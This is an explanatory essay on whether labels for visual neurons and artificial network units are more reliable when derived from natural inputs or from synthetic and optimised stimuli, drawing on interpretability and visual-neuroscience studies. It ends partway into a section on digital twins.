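# Labelling neurons and network units with natural inputs or with synthetic maximal stimuli: which labels are more reliable?

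## What a unit's label claims, and two ways of choosing the inputs

Brains and artificial neural networks both process information with many simple elements. A nerve cell in the visual cortex fires electrical impulses at a rate that depends on what the animal sees. A neuron in an artificial network computes a number from the picture or text that the network receives. Neuroscientists and AI researchers try to find out what such an element responds to and summarize the answer in a short description, called a label, such as "vertical edges" or "dog fur".

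Labels matter because people reason from them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays using a neuron labelled "lung opacity". The neuron actually responds to markings found only at one hospital, so a doctor who believed the label would trust the diagnosis for a bad reason.

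Researchers label a neuron by recording how it responds to a set of inputs. They can use inputs like those the system normally receives, or they can build stimuli that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, whether or not anything like them ever occurs in normal use. The two methods can produce different labels for the same neuron, in which case someone has to decide which label to believe.

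### Units, responses and labels

A unit is an element whose response to an input x a researcher can read as a single number, f(x). For a nerve cell the number is usually a firing rate, and for an artificial neuron it is the output value, or activation. In image networks the unit is often a channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern, each at a different position in the image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any such number computed from the input as a unit, including directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons' activations.

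Physiologists describe a visual neuron by its receptive field. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defined this as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. The term now usually also covers the effective pattern inside that region. Researchers often write this pattern as a filter, a numerical label that gives each point of the image a weight, positive where light excites the cell and negative where light suppresses it. The predicted response is the sum of each weight times the brightness at its point, or zero if that sum is negative. Many of the cat cells that Hubel and Wiesel mapped responded best to a narrow slit of light, a preference that a filter can capture, and turning the slit by five to ten degrees was usually enough to greatly weaken or abolish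 the response.

A verbal label also works as a rule h, where h(x) is 1 if the description fits the input x and 0 if it does not. Let f(x) be 1 if the unit's response to x is high, meaning above a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. The label amounts to the claim that f(x) = h(x), and a simple measure of its truth is P(f(x) = h(x)), the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree.

The label "snow" implies both that the unit responds to snow and that it does not respond otherwise. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six animal pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits all three of those pictures, so a judge who looks only at them will rate it perfect, though it also fits the three that don't make the neuron fire. The label "dog" is too narrow because it leaves out the cat. A better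 score is intersection over union, which is the number of pictures that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do either. "Pet" scores 1 on this measure, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores from the literature by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including intersection over union, correlation and the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms. Plain agreement, the share of inputs on which the label and the unit match, did not pass, since a label that applies to no input still scores 90% on a unit that fires on 10% of inputs.

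### Three tests of a label

A label can hold up in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep three properties apart.

The probe set is the set of inputs a researcher shows a unit to label it. A label's predictive reliability is how well it predicts the unit's responses to new inputs from the same distribution. A fair test uses new inputs because any label can look accurate on the inputs that suggested it.

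Stability is whether the label stays the same when the probe set, the labelling method or the annotator changes. Yan and colleagues measure one part of it by drawing 100 new probe sets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and running the labelling method on each. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect. Network Dissection matches the places where a neuron fires against hand-labelled regions of the image, while CLIP-Dissect relies on a model that pairs images with words. Resampling captures only the variation that comes from having a limited number of images. A probe set with different content may change the label even when every resample of the original gives the same one.

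A label transfers if it also holds for a matching unit in another model or animal, or for inputs unlike those in the probe set. The label "lung opacity" for the imagined X-ray neuron could pass a test of predictive reliability as long as the images came from hospitals where marked films and sick lungs tended to occur together, but it would fail a test of transfer.

### What ordinary inputs settle, and what they leave open

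The deployment distribution is the set of inputs a system receives in ordinary use, together with how often each kind occurs. For an animal, it is what reaches the senses in natural surroundings. The natural-input restriction, or ecological bound, is the rule that only responses to inputs from this distribution may characterise a unit.

The argument for the rule is that the unit is there to process these inputs, and a response to something that never occurs has no effect on what the system does. Felsen and Dan made this case for neuroscience in *A natural approach to studying vision* (2005). They argued that the goal is to understand how neural circuits process the stimuli animals encounter, which requires knowing how neurons respond to natural stimuli. There is also evidence that some neurons respond differently in natural images. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*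 (2005), Felsen, Touryan and colleagues identified the visual features each cortical neuron selects, then measured its sensitivity to those features in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells, which respond to a line of the right orientation wherever it falls in their receptive field, were more sensitive in natural images. Simple cells, for which the position of the line also matters, showed no such gain.

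The easiest way to apply the rule is to feed a large probe set to the network and look at the unit's top examples, the inputs that produce the strongest responses. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that the researcher must still choose how many examples to keep, work out what they have in common, and guess which part of each one mattered.

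That last guess can be badly wrong. Suppose an image network processes 1,000 pictures in use. Snow appears in 100 of them, and 98 of the snowy pictures contain a husky. Two other pictures show a husky on grass. The unit detects only snow, but a researcher labels it "husky". Now suppose a second set of 1,000 pictures in which snow and huskies each appear in half the images, independently.

| Content of the picture | Pictures in deployment | Pictures in the balanced set (about) |
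|---|---|---|
| Snow and a husky | 98 | 250 |
| Snow, no husky | 2 | 250 |
| A husky, no snow | 2 | 250 |
| Neither | 898 | 250 |
| Label "husky" agrees with the unit | 996 | 500 |

The wrong label, "husky", is right on 996 of 1,000 deployment pictures but does no better than chance on the balanced set. A stricter score would not have revealed the error in deployment, where intersection over union is 98/102, or 0.96, and the correlation between label and unit is 0.98. On the balanced set these fall to about one third and zero. Top examples are little help either. If the unit responds equally to all snowy deployment pictures, there is an 83% chance that nine of them picked at random all contain a husky.

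Responses to natural inputs therefore do little to distinguish labels for features that usually occur together. If two labels disagree on a share ε of the deployment inputs, their rates of agreement with the unit can differ by at most ε, which is 0.004 here. If the two features always occur together, ε is zero and no amount of natural data can distinguish the labels.

A larger probe set reduces only sampling error. Yan and colleagues prove a bound for a researcher who picks the best label from a finite list C after testing n independently drawn inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured agreement of every label on the list lies within √(ln(2|C|/δ)/(2n)) of its true value. With 1,000 candidate labels, 1,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 7 percentage points, while "snow" and "husky" differ by 0.4 percentage points. Guaranteeing the right choice between them with this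 bound would take about 1.3 million pictures. The bound covers the worst case, and an alert researcher would need far fewer, since a single husky on grass that leaves the unit silent is already evidence against "husky". But the theorem assumes that all the pictures come from one distribution, so it gives no guarantee about the balanced set, however large the sample.

How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Someone who uses "husky" to forecast the unit's behaviour on the next thousand deployment pictures can expect about four mistakes, but they can't use it to predict what will happen when the network is deployed at a ski resort.

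### What optimised inputs add

In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled a cell that had not responded to any spot of light but fired "like a machine gun" when he and Wiesel inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it. The cell was responding to the shadow of the slide's edge, not the dot. For artificial networks, Erhan and colleagues searched for inputs that activate a unit instead of relying on luck to find them.

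Their method, activation maximisation, looks for the input

x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where f(x) is the unit's graded response, before any threshold, and the condition holds the overall strength of the image at a fixed value ρ. The search starts from random pixels. At each step a computer works out how a small change in each pixel would alter f(x), shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, rescales the image and repeats until the response stops climbing. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points per unit on networks for handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The usual name for such a picture today is a feature visualisation.

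The argument for preferring optimised images to top examples comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), who wrote in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". A pixel changes during the search only if changing it alters the unit's response. The snow unit's response does not depend on ears or muzzles, so nothing in the search pushes the image towards a dog. A photograph of snow can include a husky simply because both were in the scene.

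The same article describes a drawback of optimisation. An unconstrained search ends in fine-grained noise to which the network responds strongly, much like an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier. The noise does cause the response, but it never appears in use. Optimisation can therefore rule out the husky and still fail to separate the causes that operate in deployment from those that do not. Restricting the search to natural inputs makes that separation automatically.

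Researchers reduce the noise by adding constraints. They can penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or require the image to keep activating the unit after small shifts, rotations or changes of scale. They can also confine the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, rates as realistic. Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search to plain dataset examples, so "synthetic" covers images that vary widely in how natural they are. The more realistic the images, the greater the risk of misleading correlations. If huskies always appear on snow in the second network's training photographs, that network may add a husky to an image of snow, and the researcher may be unable to tell whether the husky came from the unit or from the second network.

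A single optimised image can also mislead. One channel in Olah and colleagues' network produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better label. They then tested this hypothesis on natural images, which broadly supported it. The channel even responded to a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

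Others have since questioned how far feature visualisations can be trusted. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) changed a network's visualisations at will while leaving its behaviour on natural images almost unchanged. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that people predicted responses better from natural examples than from feature visualisations. They also noted that a maximum doesn't show a unit's weaker responses.

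### Artificial without being extreme

Driving a unit to its maximum is one way to separate features that occur together. The balanced set of snow and huskies also does this, with ordinary images such as a dog on a lawn. Neuroscientists have long worked this way, using bars, gratings and random patterns whose properties they control. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defended the practice against the growing use of photographs and films.

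Rust and Movshon's central objection to natural stimuli is a general form of the husky problem. When a neuron fires during a natural scene, the feature that a researcher finds there may have driven it, or may only tend to accompany the feature that did. Statistical corrections exist, but in a system of unknown design they require assumptions about the computation that the researcher is trying to discover. Rust and Movshon concluded that researchers should build models with artificial stimuli and test them with natural ones. They listed five discoveries that took researchers beyond the older filter models of the primary visual cortex, such as adjustments for contrast and suppression from outside the receptive field, and noted that all five came from synthetic stimuli. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because by their own account the classical tradition in this area relied on simple synthetic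 stimuli. They made an exception for higher brain areas with complex, little-understood neurons, where natural stimuli may be the best or only place to start.

Rust and Movshon agreed with Felsen and Dan that responses to natural scenes should remain the standard for judging any model, however the researcher arrived at it. They disagreed about where hypotheses should come from.

### Natural images are not always deployment images

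Both sides use the term "natural" inputs without saying which inputs they mean, and in practice researchers use a collection that somebody else assembled. Borowski and colleagues took their natural images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs on which their network had trained. These photographs are natural in the sense that nobody optimised them to excite a unit, but they can differ from the images a network processes in deployment. A network that sorts pictures from a wildlife camera, for example, receives night frames, blurred frames and hours of empty undergrowth. A photograph on a laboratory screen also differs somewhat from what a cat or a monkey sees as it moves about.

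The choice of photographs can change a neuron's label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network twice with Network Dissection, changing only the photographs. They used 19,733 images from ADE20k for one set of labels and 10,103 from Pascal for the other. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. For example, Network Dissection labelled neuron 239 "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

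Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Poor fit may also contribute. Neuron 239 scored only 0.069 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so neither word described it well. Some neurons may respond to several unrelated things, and the label would then depend on which of those things the collection contained.

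Until then, researchers had chosen probe sets almost entirely by which collections had the necessary annotations. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images whose distribution resembles that of the network's training data. This advice is sound but incomplete, because training data can also come to differ from the inputs a system receives in deployment. A researcher who wants "natural inputs" to mean the inputs the system actually receives has to sample from the place where it works.

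## Receptive fields measured with natural scenes, noise and gratings

The label for a neuron early in the visual system is usually a filter, which researchers compute from recordings rather than guess from examples. This makes it fairly easy to test how the choice of inputs affects the label. Researchers can estimate one filter from the cell's responses to photographs or films and another from its responses to artificial patterns, then check which better predicts the same cell's responses to new stimuli.

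Most of the artificial patterns are gratings, short bars or white noise. Gratings are regular stripes, and short bars are small line segments scattered over the screen. White noise looks like the static on an old television. Each pixel's brightness is random and independent of its neighbours and of the previous frame.

### From spikes to a filter

The basic method is to show the animal a long sequence of images and average the ones that came just before each spike, or electrical impulse. If the average is bright in one spot, light there probably helps make the neuron fire. This spike-triggered average works well with white noise, but in natural scenes neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, so a pixel that has no effect on the neuron will also look bright in the average if it is next to one that has an effect. This is the same problem as with the husky on the snow, but it can be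 corrected when estimating a filter.

Let s be the spike-triggered average, measured relative to the mean image, and let C be the covariance matrix of the stimuli, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. If the neuron's response is a weighted sum of the pixels' brightness, s is proportional to Cw, where w is the true filter. Multiplying by the inverse of C recovers the filter, up to its overall size:

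w = C⁻¹s.

Take an image of just two pixels, each with a variance of 1, whose brightness has a correlation of 0.9. The neuron responds only to the left pixel, so its true filter is (1, 0). The spike-triggered average comes out as (1, 0.9), as if the right pixel mattered almost as much. The correction gives

w = (1 − 0.9 × 0.9, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1) / 0.19 = (1, 0).

The measured average is never exact, because recordings are short and a neuron's response to the same image varies. Suppose it is (1, 0.85) instead of (1, 0.9). The corrected filter is then about (1.24, −0.26), so a pixel that has no effect on the cell appears to suppress it.

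Such a small error has such a large effect because the difference between the two pixels varies little from image to image. Its variance, given by an eigenvalue of C, is 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the pixels' shared brightness. If the neuron is equally noisy whatever the image, the error variance of the corrected filter is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so it is 19 times as large for the difference as for the shared brightness. White noise of the same contrast has an eigenvalue of 1 in both directions. Measuring the neuron's response equally well with the correlated images therefore takes just over half as many frames as with white noise for shared brightness, but ten times as many for the difference.

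In a real photograph, the brightness that neighbouring pixels share forms broad areas of light and dark, and the differences between them form fine detail. Researchers usually reduce errors in the fine detail by regularisation, which favours small or smooth filters. The estimated filter is then less noisy, but it depends partly on what the researcher assumed a filter should look like.

### When the correction fails

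Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and many stay silent until the stimulus is strong enough, so the standard linear-nonlinear model passes the filter's output through a response curve that converts it into a firing rate. If the stimulus is Gaussian noise, whose brightness values follow a bell curve, the corrected average still recovers the right filter for almost any response curve. With other stimuli it may not, even if the pixels are uncorrelated.

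Three equally common images are enough to show this. The left pixel is dark in the first, grey in the second and bright in the third, with values of −1, 0 and 1. The right pixel has values of 1, −2 and 1 in the same order. The two pixels are uncorrelated. A neuron that fires only when the left pixel is bright has a spike-triggered average of (1, 1), which the correction turns into (1.5, 0.5). The right pixel still seems to excite the neuron, although it has no effect.

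The right pixel's values in this example are lopsided, with two small steps up and one large step down. Brightness in natural scenes is also lopsided. In *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) warn that this asymmetry can bias receptive-field estimates, as can the strong correlations between pixels, and they developed a correction for it.

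Part of the difference between natural and noise filters therefore comes from the estimation method. Sharpee, Miller and Stryker (2008) examined this effect in *On the Importance of Static Nonlinearity in Estimating Spatiotemporal Neural Filters With Natural Stimuli*. They recorded simple cells in the primary visual cortex of cats and estimated each filter twice, once with the corrected average and once with a method that accounts for the response curve. The two methods gave similar filters for noise but could give profoundly different ones for natural stimuli, where the filters that accounted for the curve predicted responses better. Noise and natural-scene filters still differed under this second method, but less than under the corrected average.

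Receptive fields are harder to estimate when a cell needs more than one filter, as many do. Spike-triggered covariance, the usual way to find several filters from noise, is unbiased only for Gaussian stimuli, as Rowekamp and Sharpee (2011) explain in *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli*. Fitting filters one at a time is quicker than fitting them together, but correlations between pixels in natural scenes can bias each new filter towards features that don't drive the cell. Rowekamp and Sharpee found that, for most cells in recordings from the primary visual cortex, three filters fitted together predicted responses to natural scenes better than three fitted in sequence. Their algorithms could fit only about three filters together.

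Natural stimuli make a filter harder to estimate. They may still be worth using if the cell behaves differently when shown natural scenes, or if artificial patterns don't trigger some of its behavior.

### Predicting one kind of stimulus from another

In *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake macaques during a stimulus with natural statistics and during a rapid sequence of gratings. For each neuron, they fitted one model to each set of recordings, then used both models to predict responses to a new natural stimulus. On average, the models fitted to natural stimuli were more than twice as accurate as those fitted to gratings, and they predicted responses better for over 75% of the neurons.

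The two sets of models differed mainly in suppression. The natural models often had a stronger suppressive effect late in the response, and their suppressive regions had shifted. These changes accounted for the whole difference in accuracy. Describing the cells only by what excites them would have missed most of what the natural stimulus added.

This is good evidence that natural inputs make predictions more reliable, but it doesn't show much about transfer because the final test used only natural stimuli. Only the grating models had to predict an unfamiliar kind of stimulus.

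In *Natural versus Synthetic Stimuli for Estimating Receptive Field Models*, Talebi and Baker (2012) recorded simple cells in area 18 of the cat's visual cortex while showing white noise, short bars and natural images. They estimated a model from each type of stimulus, then used it to predict responses to the same type, to the other two and to gratings. Models from natural images best predicted responses to the other types. White noise often drove the cells weakly, which made the estimated filters noisy, while bars and natural images both gave clear filters.

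The fitting method may have favoured natural images in this comparison, according to *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr. Talebi and Baker's program started from a blank filter, improved it in small steps and stopped when its predictions for held-back data began to get worse. With white noise, each step enlarges the filter without changing its shape. With natural images, the early steps mainly capture broad patches of light and dark, and the fine detail comes later. In the two-pixel example, five steps of size 0.5 produce a filter of about (0.61, 0.39), still far from (1, 0).

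Stopping early thus smooths the filters from natural images but not those from noise. Receptive fields are fairly smooth, so only the natural-image filters benefited from a sensible assumption of smoothness.

The xcorr post also criticizes Talebi and Baker for fitting the response curve only after settling on the filter, and for using the same curve to predict responses to another type of stimulus. Visual neurons adjust their sensitivity to the contrast of what they see, so a curve measured with one type of stimulus may have the wrong threshold and slope for another. According to the post, some of these problems should cancel out, and the overall result is still convincing.

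That seems fair as practical advice. If white noise barely makes a cell fire, an hour of recording with it yields little information, however well the researcher analyses it. But while weak responses are a reason to doubt the noise filters in that experiment, they don't show that a good filter from noise would transfer less well.

### One filter or three

More recent recordings from cats suggest that the stimulus can change how many filters a cell appears to have. Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells*, showed anaesthetised cats alternating blocks of Gaussian white noise and natural scenes. There were six blocks of each type, with 12,000 images per block, and both types had the same overall contrast. Their model of each cell could include several filters, each with its own curve, and they used separate test data to decide how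 many filters to keep.

Natural scenes gave about twice as many filters as noise. One example cell had three filters with natural scenes and one with noise. Of the 53 cells with a usable receptive field from both stimuli, 78% had more filters with natural scenes and 8% had more with noise. Of 92 cells tuned to orientation, natural scenes produced a receptive field for 87 and noise for 58.

In most cells, the extra filters found with natural scenes were not due to having more data. The cells fired about 78% more spikes to natural scenes than to noise, which makes weak filters easier to detect, so Almasi and colleagues matched the number of spikes in the 32 cells that had shown extra filters with natural scenes. The extra filters remained in 83% of these cells. The researchers also used all the filters from natural scenes in the noise models and refitted the curves. This never improved the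 predictions for new noise images, so the fitting procedure had not overlooked filters that affected the responses to noise.

Alternatively, noise may never contain enough of the features that the filters detect. A random pattern rarely resembles a clean edge, even faintly. For one typical filter, the feature it detects reached about 35% of its maximum contrast in natural scenes but only 10% in noise. A filter that matters only at high contrast would not show up in measurements made with noise, even if the cell worked the same way with both kinds of stimulus.

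Almasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the response curves over the low contrasts that both stimuli cover, and no cell fitted it. Wherever noise gave fewer filters, the curves differed even at low contrast. For features identified with both stimuli, 52 of the 53 cells responded more strongly during noise than during natural scenes at the same low contrast. This looks like adaptation, in which cells become more sensitive when strong features are scarce. The researchers could not exclude other nonlinear effects, such as suppression from outside the receptive field.

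The filters from noise were mostly incomplete rather than wrong. In 90% of the cells, the researchers could replace them with combinations of the natural-scene filters without predicting responses to noise significantly worse. A label based on noise would therefore usually name something the cell also responds to in natural scenes, but it would often be incomplete. Labels of units in language models similarly depend on the choice of text.

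### A test in the retina

Adaptation to natural scenes could begin in the cortex or before the signals leave the eye. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026), Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues looked for it in the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They used recordings from two retinas of marmoset monkeys, placed on a grid of electrodes and shown white noise, then a naturalistic movie with simulated eye movements.

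The analysis covered 172 cells that responded reliably to both stimuli. ON cells fire when light increases at the centre of their receptive field, and OFF cells fire when it decreases. Midget cells have smaller receptive fields than parasol cells. The fourth group, "large OFF", was a mixture of cells that match no known type.

A ganglion cell's receptive field typically has a centre and a surround. Light in the surround has the opposite effect to light in the centre, so the cell responds more to local contrast than to overall brightness. Vystrčilová and colleagues modelled each spatial filter as a narrow bell-shaped curve minus a broader one. They added temporal filters, which describe how a frame's influence changes over the next third of a second, and a function that converts the result into a firing rate. They fitted one model to the noise and another to the movie, using the same number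 of frames for each.

They then took the model fitted to the movie, froze its spatial filters and retrained only the temporal filters and the response curve on noise. If a cell has one fixed spatial receptive field and both stimuli give a good estimate of it, this hybrid should predict responses to noise as accurately as a model trained entirely on noise. They did the reverse too, freezing the spatial filters fitted to noise and retraining the rest on the movie. Refitting the response curve also addresses one criticism of Talebi and Baker's comparison, because a change in a cell's overall sensitivity is no longer mistaken for an error in the filter.

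Accuracy here is the correlation between predicted and recorded firing on noise or film excluded from the training data.

| Cell group | Cells | Accuracy on noise, noise filter | Loss with movie filter | Accuracy on movie, movie filter | Loss with noise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 51 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 69 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 36 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
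| Large OFF | 16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

In every group, a filter estimated from one stimulus predicted responses to the other less well than that stimulus's own filter did. The loss was 0.08 to 0.20 when movie filters predicted responses to noise, and 0.02 to 0.08 when noise filters predicted responses to the movie. The second loss was smaller than *Testing pseudo-linear models of responses to natural scenes in primate retina* (Heitman, Brackbill and colleagues, 2016) had suggested. Noise looks like the better source for a filter that has to work on both stimuli, which is the opposite of what Talebi and Baker found.

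But the smaller loss on movies doesn't mean that noise gave the more accurate filter. Suppose a cell's filter is (1, 0) and a researcher uses (0.5, 0.5) instead. The outputs of these two filters have a correlation of 0.71 on white noise and 0.97 on the two-pixel images whose pixels have a correlation of 0.9. The same mismatch therefore leaves ten times as much variance unexplained on noise as on the correlated images, whichever filter is right.

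Vystrčilová and colleagues also note that most of the energy in their movie is in coarse patterns, which account for most of the correlation between prediction and recording. The filters differed more in fine detail, so a noise filter could be substantially wrong for the movie and still score well.

### Adaptation or poor measurement

The filters of all four groups had stronger surrounds with the movie than with noise. Midget cells also had larger centres with the movie, while the centres of the other groups stayed about the same size. To check that the bell-shaped hills had not forced this result, the researchers fitted a second model in which each of the 225 pixels in the spatial filter could take any value. Its results were the same, except that the large OFF cells, which were the least reliable and the hardest to predict, had smaller centres with the movie.

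One explanation is that the cells adapt, so each estimate describes the receptive field during the stimulus used to measure it. The other is that the receptive field stays the same but the movie constrains the model poorly, as in the two-pixel example, where correlated images left the difference between the pixels uncertain. Movie filters would then fail on noise because they were bad estimates.

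Vystrčilová and colleagues favour adaptation, mainly because of the surround. Physiologists have long known that ganglion cells have a surround, but it was largely absent from the noise filters. It should have appeared there if noise gave the more accurate picture of a fixed receptive field. The researchers conclude that the cells don't use the surround when the stimulus is noise.

The filters measured with natural movies and with noise could still be partial estimates of a single receptive field. A surround is broad and shallow, and its effect comes from small weights added up over many pixels. Natural movies vary strongly in such sums, as the two-pixel images varied in shared brightness. A natural movie could therefore be the better stimulus for measuring the surround, while noise is better for the fine structure of the centre. A model that describes the whole surround with a few numbers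 makes this explanation less likely, since it can pool evidence from many pixels, but doesn't rule it out.

The smoothing problem from Talebi and Baker's experiment could arise here too, because Vystrčilová and colleagues also stopped training when predictions for held-back data no longer improved. Stopping early on correlated images tends to blur a filter. Blur might help explain the larger centres of the midget cells, but not the stronger surrounds, because it would weaken a surround.

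Screen brightness is a less likely explanation. The movie was 25% dimmer on average than the noise, but dim light tends to weaken surrounds. Neither stimulus was dark enough to switch the retina from cone to rod vision, which is when receptive fields usually grow.

Better evidence for adaptation comes from the cat's cortex. In *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*, Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006) used an estimation method designed to avoid the biases of natural stimuli. They found that filters changed between noise and natural scenes, over a period of 40 seconds to many minutes. There is no reason for a bias in the calculation to build up gradually after the stimulus changes. Adaptation is therefore a credible explanation in the retina too, though this study doesn't establish that it happens there.

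The most direct test would be to measure the receptive field with the same third stimulus after the retina has adapted to the movie and again after it has adapted to noise. Any bias from that stimulus would be the same in both measurements, so a difference between them would have to come from the cells. Vystrčilová and colleagues call this the ideal design but had no such recordings. Their experiment shows that one spatial filter of this kind, estimated in this way, does not work equally well for the movie and for noise, but it does not show how much of that is due to the cell.

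They also asked what the cells might gain by adapting. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, the eye saves capacity in the optic nerve by not sending information that the brain could predict from neighbouring points. Natural scenes contain a lot of this redundancy, and a stronger surround should remove some of it by subtracting the neighbourhood from the centre. In three of the four groups it removed almost none. In ON parasol cells, the movie filters moved the spectrum 10% of the way to one without this redundancy, and the noise filters moved it 3%. A filter that the researchers designed to remove the redundancy, with a centre of the same size, moved it 88%. The stronger surround either serves some other purpose or contributes little to this one.

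### Why the cat and the marmoset disagree

The two experiments differ in ways that could reverse the result. White noise often failed to drive Talebi and Baker's cortical cells, so the filters estimated from it were poor. In the marmoset retina, cells responded as reliably to noise as to the movie. Vystrčilová and colleagues correlated each cell's average response on odd-numbered trials with its average on even-numbered trials, and the correlation was 0.77 for both stimuli. Excluding unreliable cells beforehand helped, but ganglion cells are also easier to excite than cortical cells that respond to edges at a certain angle.

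This suggests a rule of thumb. If noise drives a cell well, it measures every part of the filter evenly and gives an estimate that is also useful for other stimuli. If noise barely drives the cell, natural images are likely to do better despite their correlations. Both experiments fit the rule, but neither was designed to test it, and they also differed in the animals, the models and the refitting of the response curve.

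### Nonlinearities that natural scenes leave unused

Artificial stimuli can miss properties of a neuron, but they can also reveal real ones that hardly matter in ordinary use. *Synaptic Rectification Controls Nonlinear Spatial Integration of Natural Visual Inputs* (Turner and Rieke, 2016) describes an example in parasol cells of the primate retina.

Both ON and OFF parasol cells respond strongly to artificial patterns such as fine black and white stripes that replace an even grey. Neither type can simply be adding up the light in its receptive field, because the bright and dark stripes would cancel out and the cell would not respond. With natural images, ON parasol cells come surprisingly close to simple addition, but OFF parasol cells still depart from it, and a model has to account for this to predict their responses well.

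In an experiment with stripes, a label such as "responds to fine texture regardless of average brightness" would be correct for both ON and OFF parasol cells. In natural scenes, it would be a useful guide to what OFF parasol cells do but misleading for ON parasol cells. The researcher could not have told the two types apart using artificial patterns alone, and would hardly have suspected from natural images alone that ON parasol cells were capable of this behaviour.

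### Building a model and testing it

Two articles in the December 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* took opposite sides on how to use natural stimuli. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan objected that most ideas about sensory processing had come from simple stimuli with a few adjustable properties. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) raises a similar objection, calling a limited set of simple stimuli inadequate because it covers only a very small range of possible visual features.

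Rust and Movshon, in *In praise of artifice*, did not dispute that models often predict responses to natural scenes badly, but they attributed the errors to the models. Most methods that estimate filters from natural scenes, they pointed out, fit some version of a 1980s design in which one or more filters are followed by a response curve. That design lacks the contrast adjustments and other mechanisms that later work with synthetic stimuli revealed, and a natural scene engages most of them at once. A model without these mechanisms will fail on natural scenes, and its failure doesn't mean that the scenes exposed anything new.

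David, Vinje and Gallant's grating models may have done badly because gratings are too simple, or because the models could not represent how suppression changes from one stimulus to another. If the second explanation is right, a richer model should be able to generalize from gratings to natural scenes.

Mante and colleagues built a model of responses at an early stage of vision from experiments with gratings at different levels of brightness and contrast. The model also predicted responses to "an entirely different class of visual stimuli", as the neuroscientist Garrett Stanley put it in a commentary quoted by Medical Xpress (2008). It did so even though it left out some known nonlinear mechanisms. Gratings were sufficient here because the researchers had varied brightness and contrast, the properties to which the cells adjust.

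The case is weaker for the cortex. Rust and Movshon wrote that nobody had shown neurons in the primary visual cortex responding to natural stimuli in a way that the full, updated model could not capture. They also acknowledged that nobody had a method for fitting that full model to an individual cell. Without such a fit, researchers could not use natural scenes to prove the model wrong, so the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence for it. Researchers have since built much more flexible models, including digital twins, which are networks trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons.

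Rust and Movshon had a good answer to what to do after a model fails on natural scenes. The failure shows that something is missing but not what, and finding out requires stimuli that differ in one chosen respect. An experiment on complex cells by Felsen, Dan and colleagues illustrates this, even though Felsen and Dan argued for the other side. To find out why the cells were more sensitive in natural images, the researchers made synthetic images that shared only some properties with natural ones. Some had the natural balance of coarse and fine patterns, and others had the natural alignment of those patterns, which produces sharp edges. The increase in sensitivity depended on the alignment.

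The same approach would help settle the dispute about the marmoset retina. Testing with noise that has the movie's balance of coarse and fine patterns, but not its edges and objects, would show whether correlations between pixels are enough to strengthen the surround. Presenting the same brief probe after each stimulus would show whether the surround had changed or only the researchers' ability to measure it.

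## Best natural and best synthetic images for neurons in visual cortex

A laboratory monkey can view up to about 20,000 images a day. At that rate, ranking ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs for one neuron would take more than two months, and the electrode would stop picking up that neuron long before then. Optimising an image is even harder, because each step requires knowing how changing each pixel would alter the response. Researchers therefore train a network, called a digital twin, to predict the recorded neurons' responses, and use it instead of the animal to search for the best images.

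### How a digital twin works

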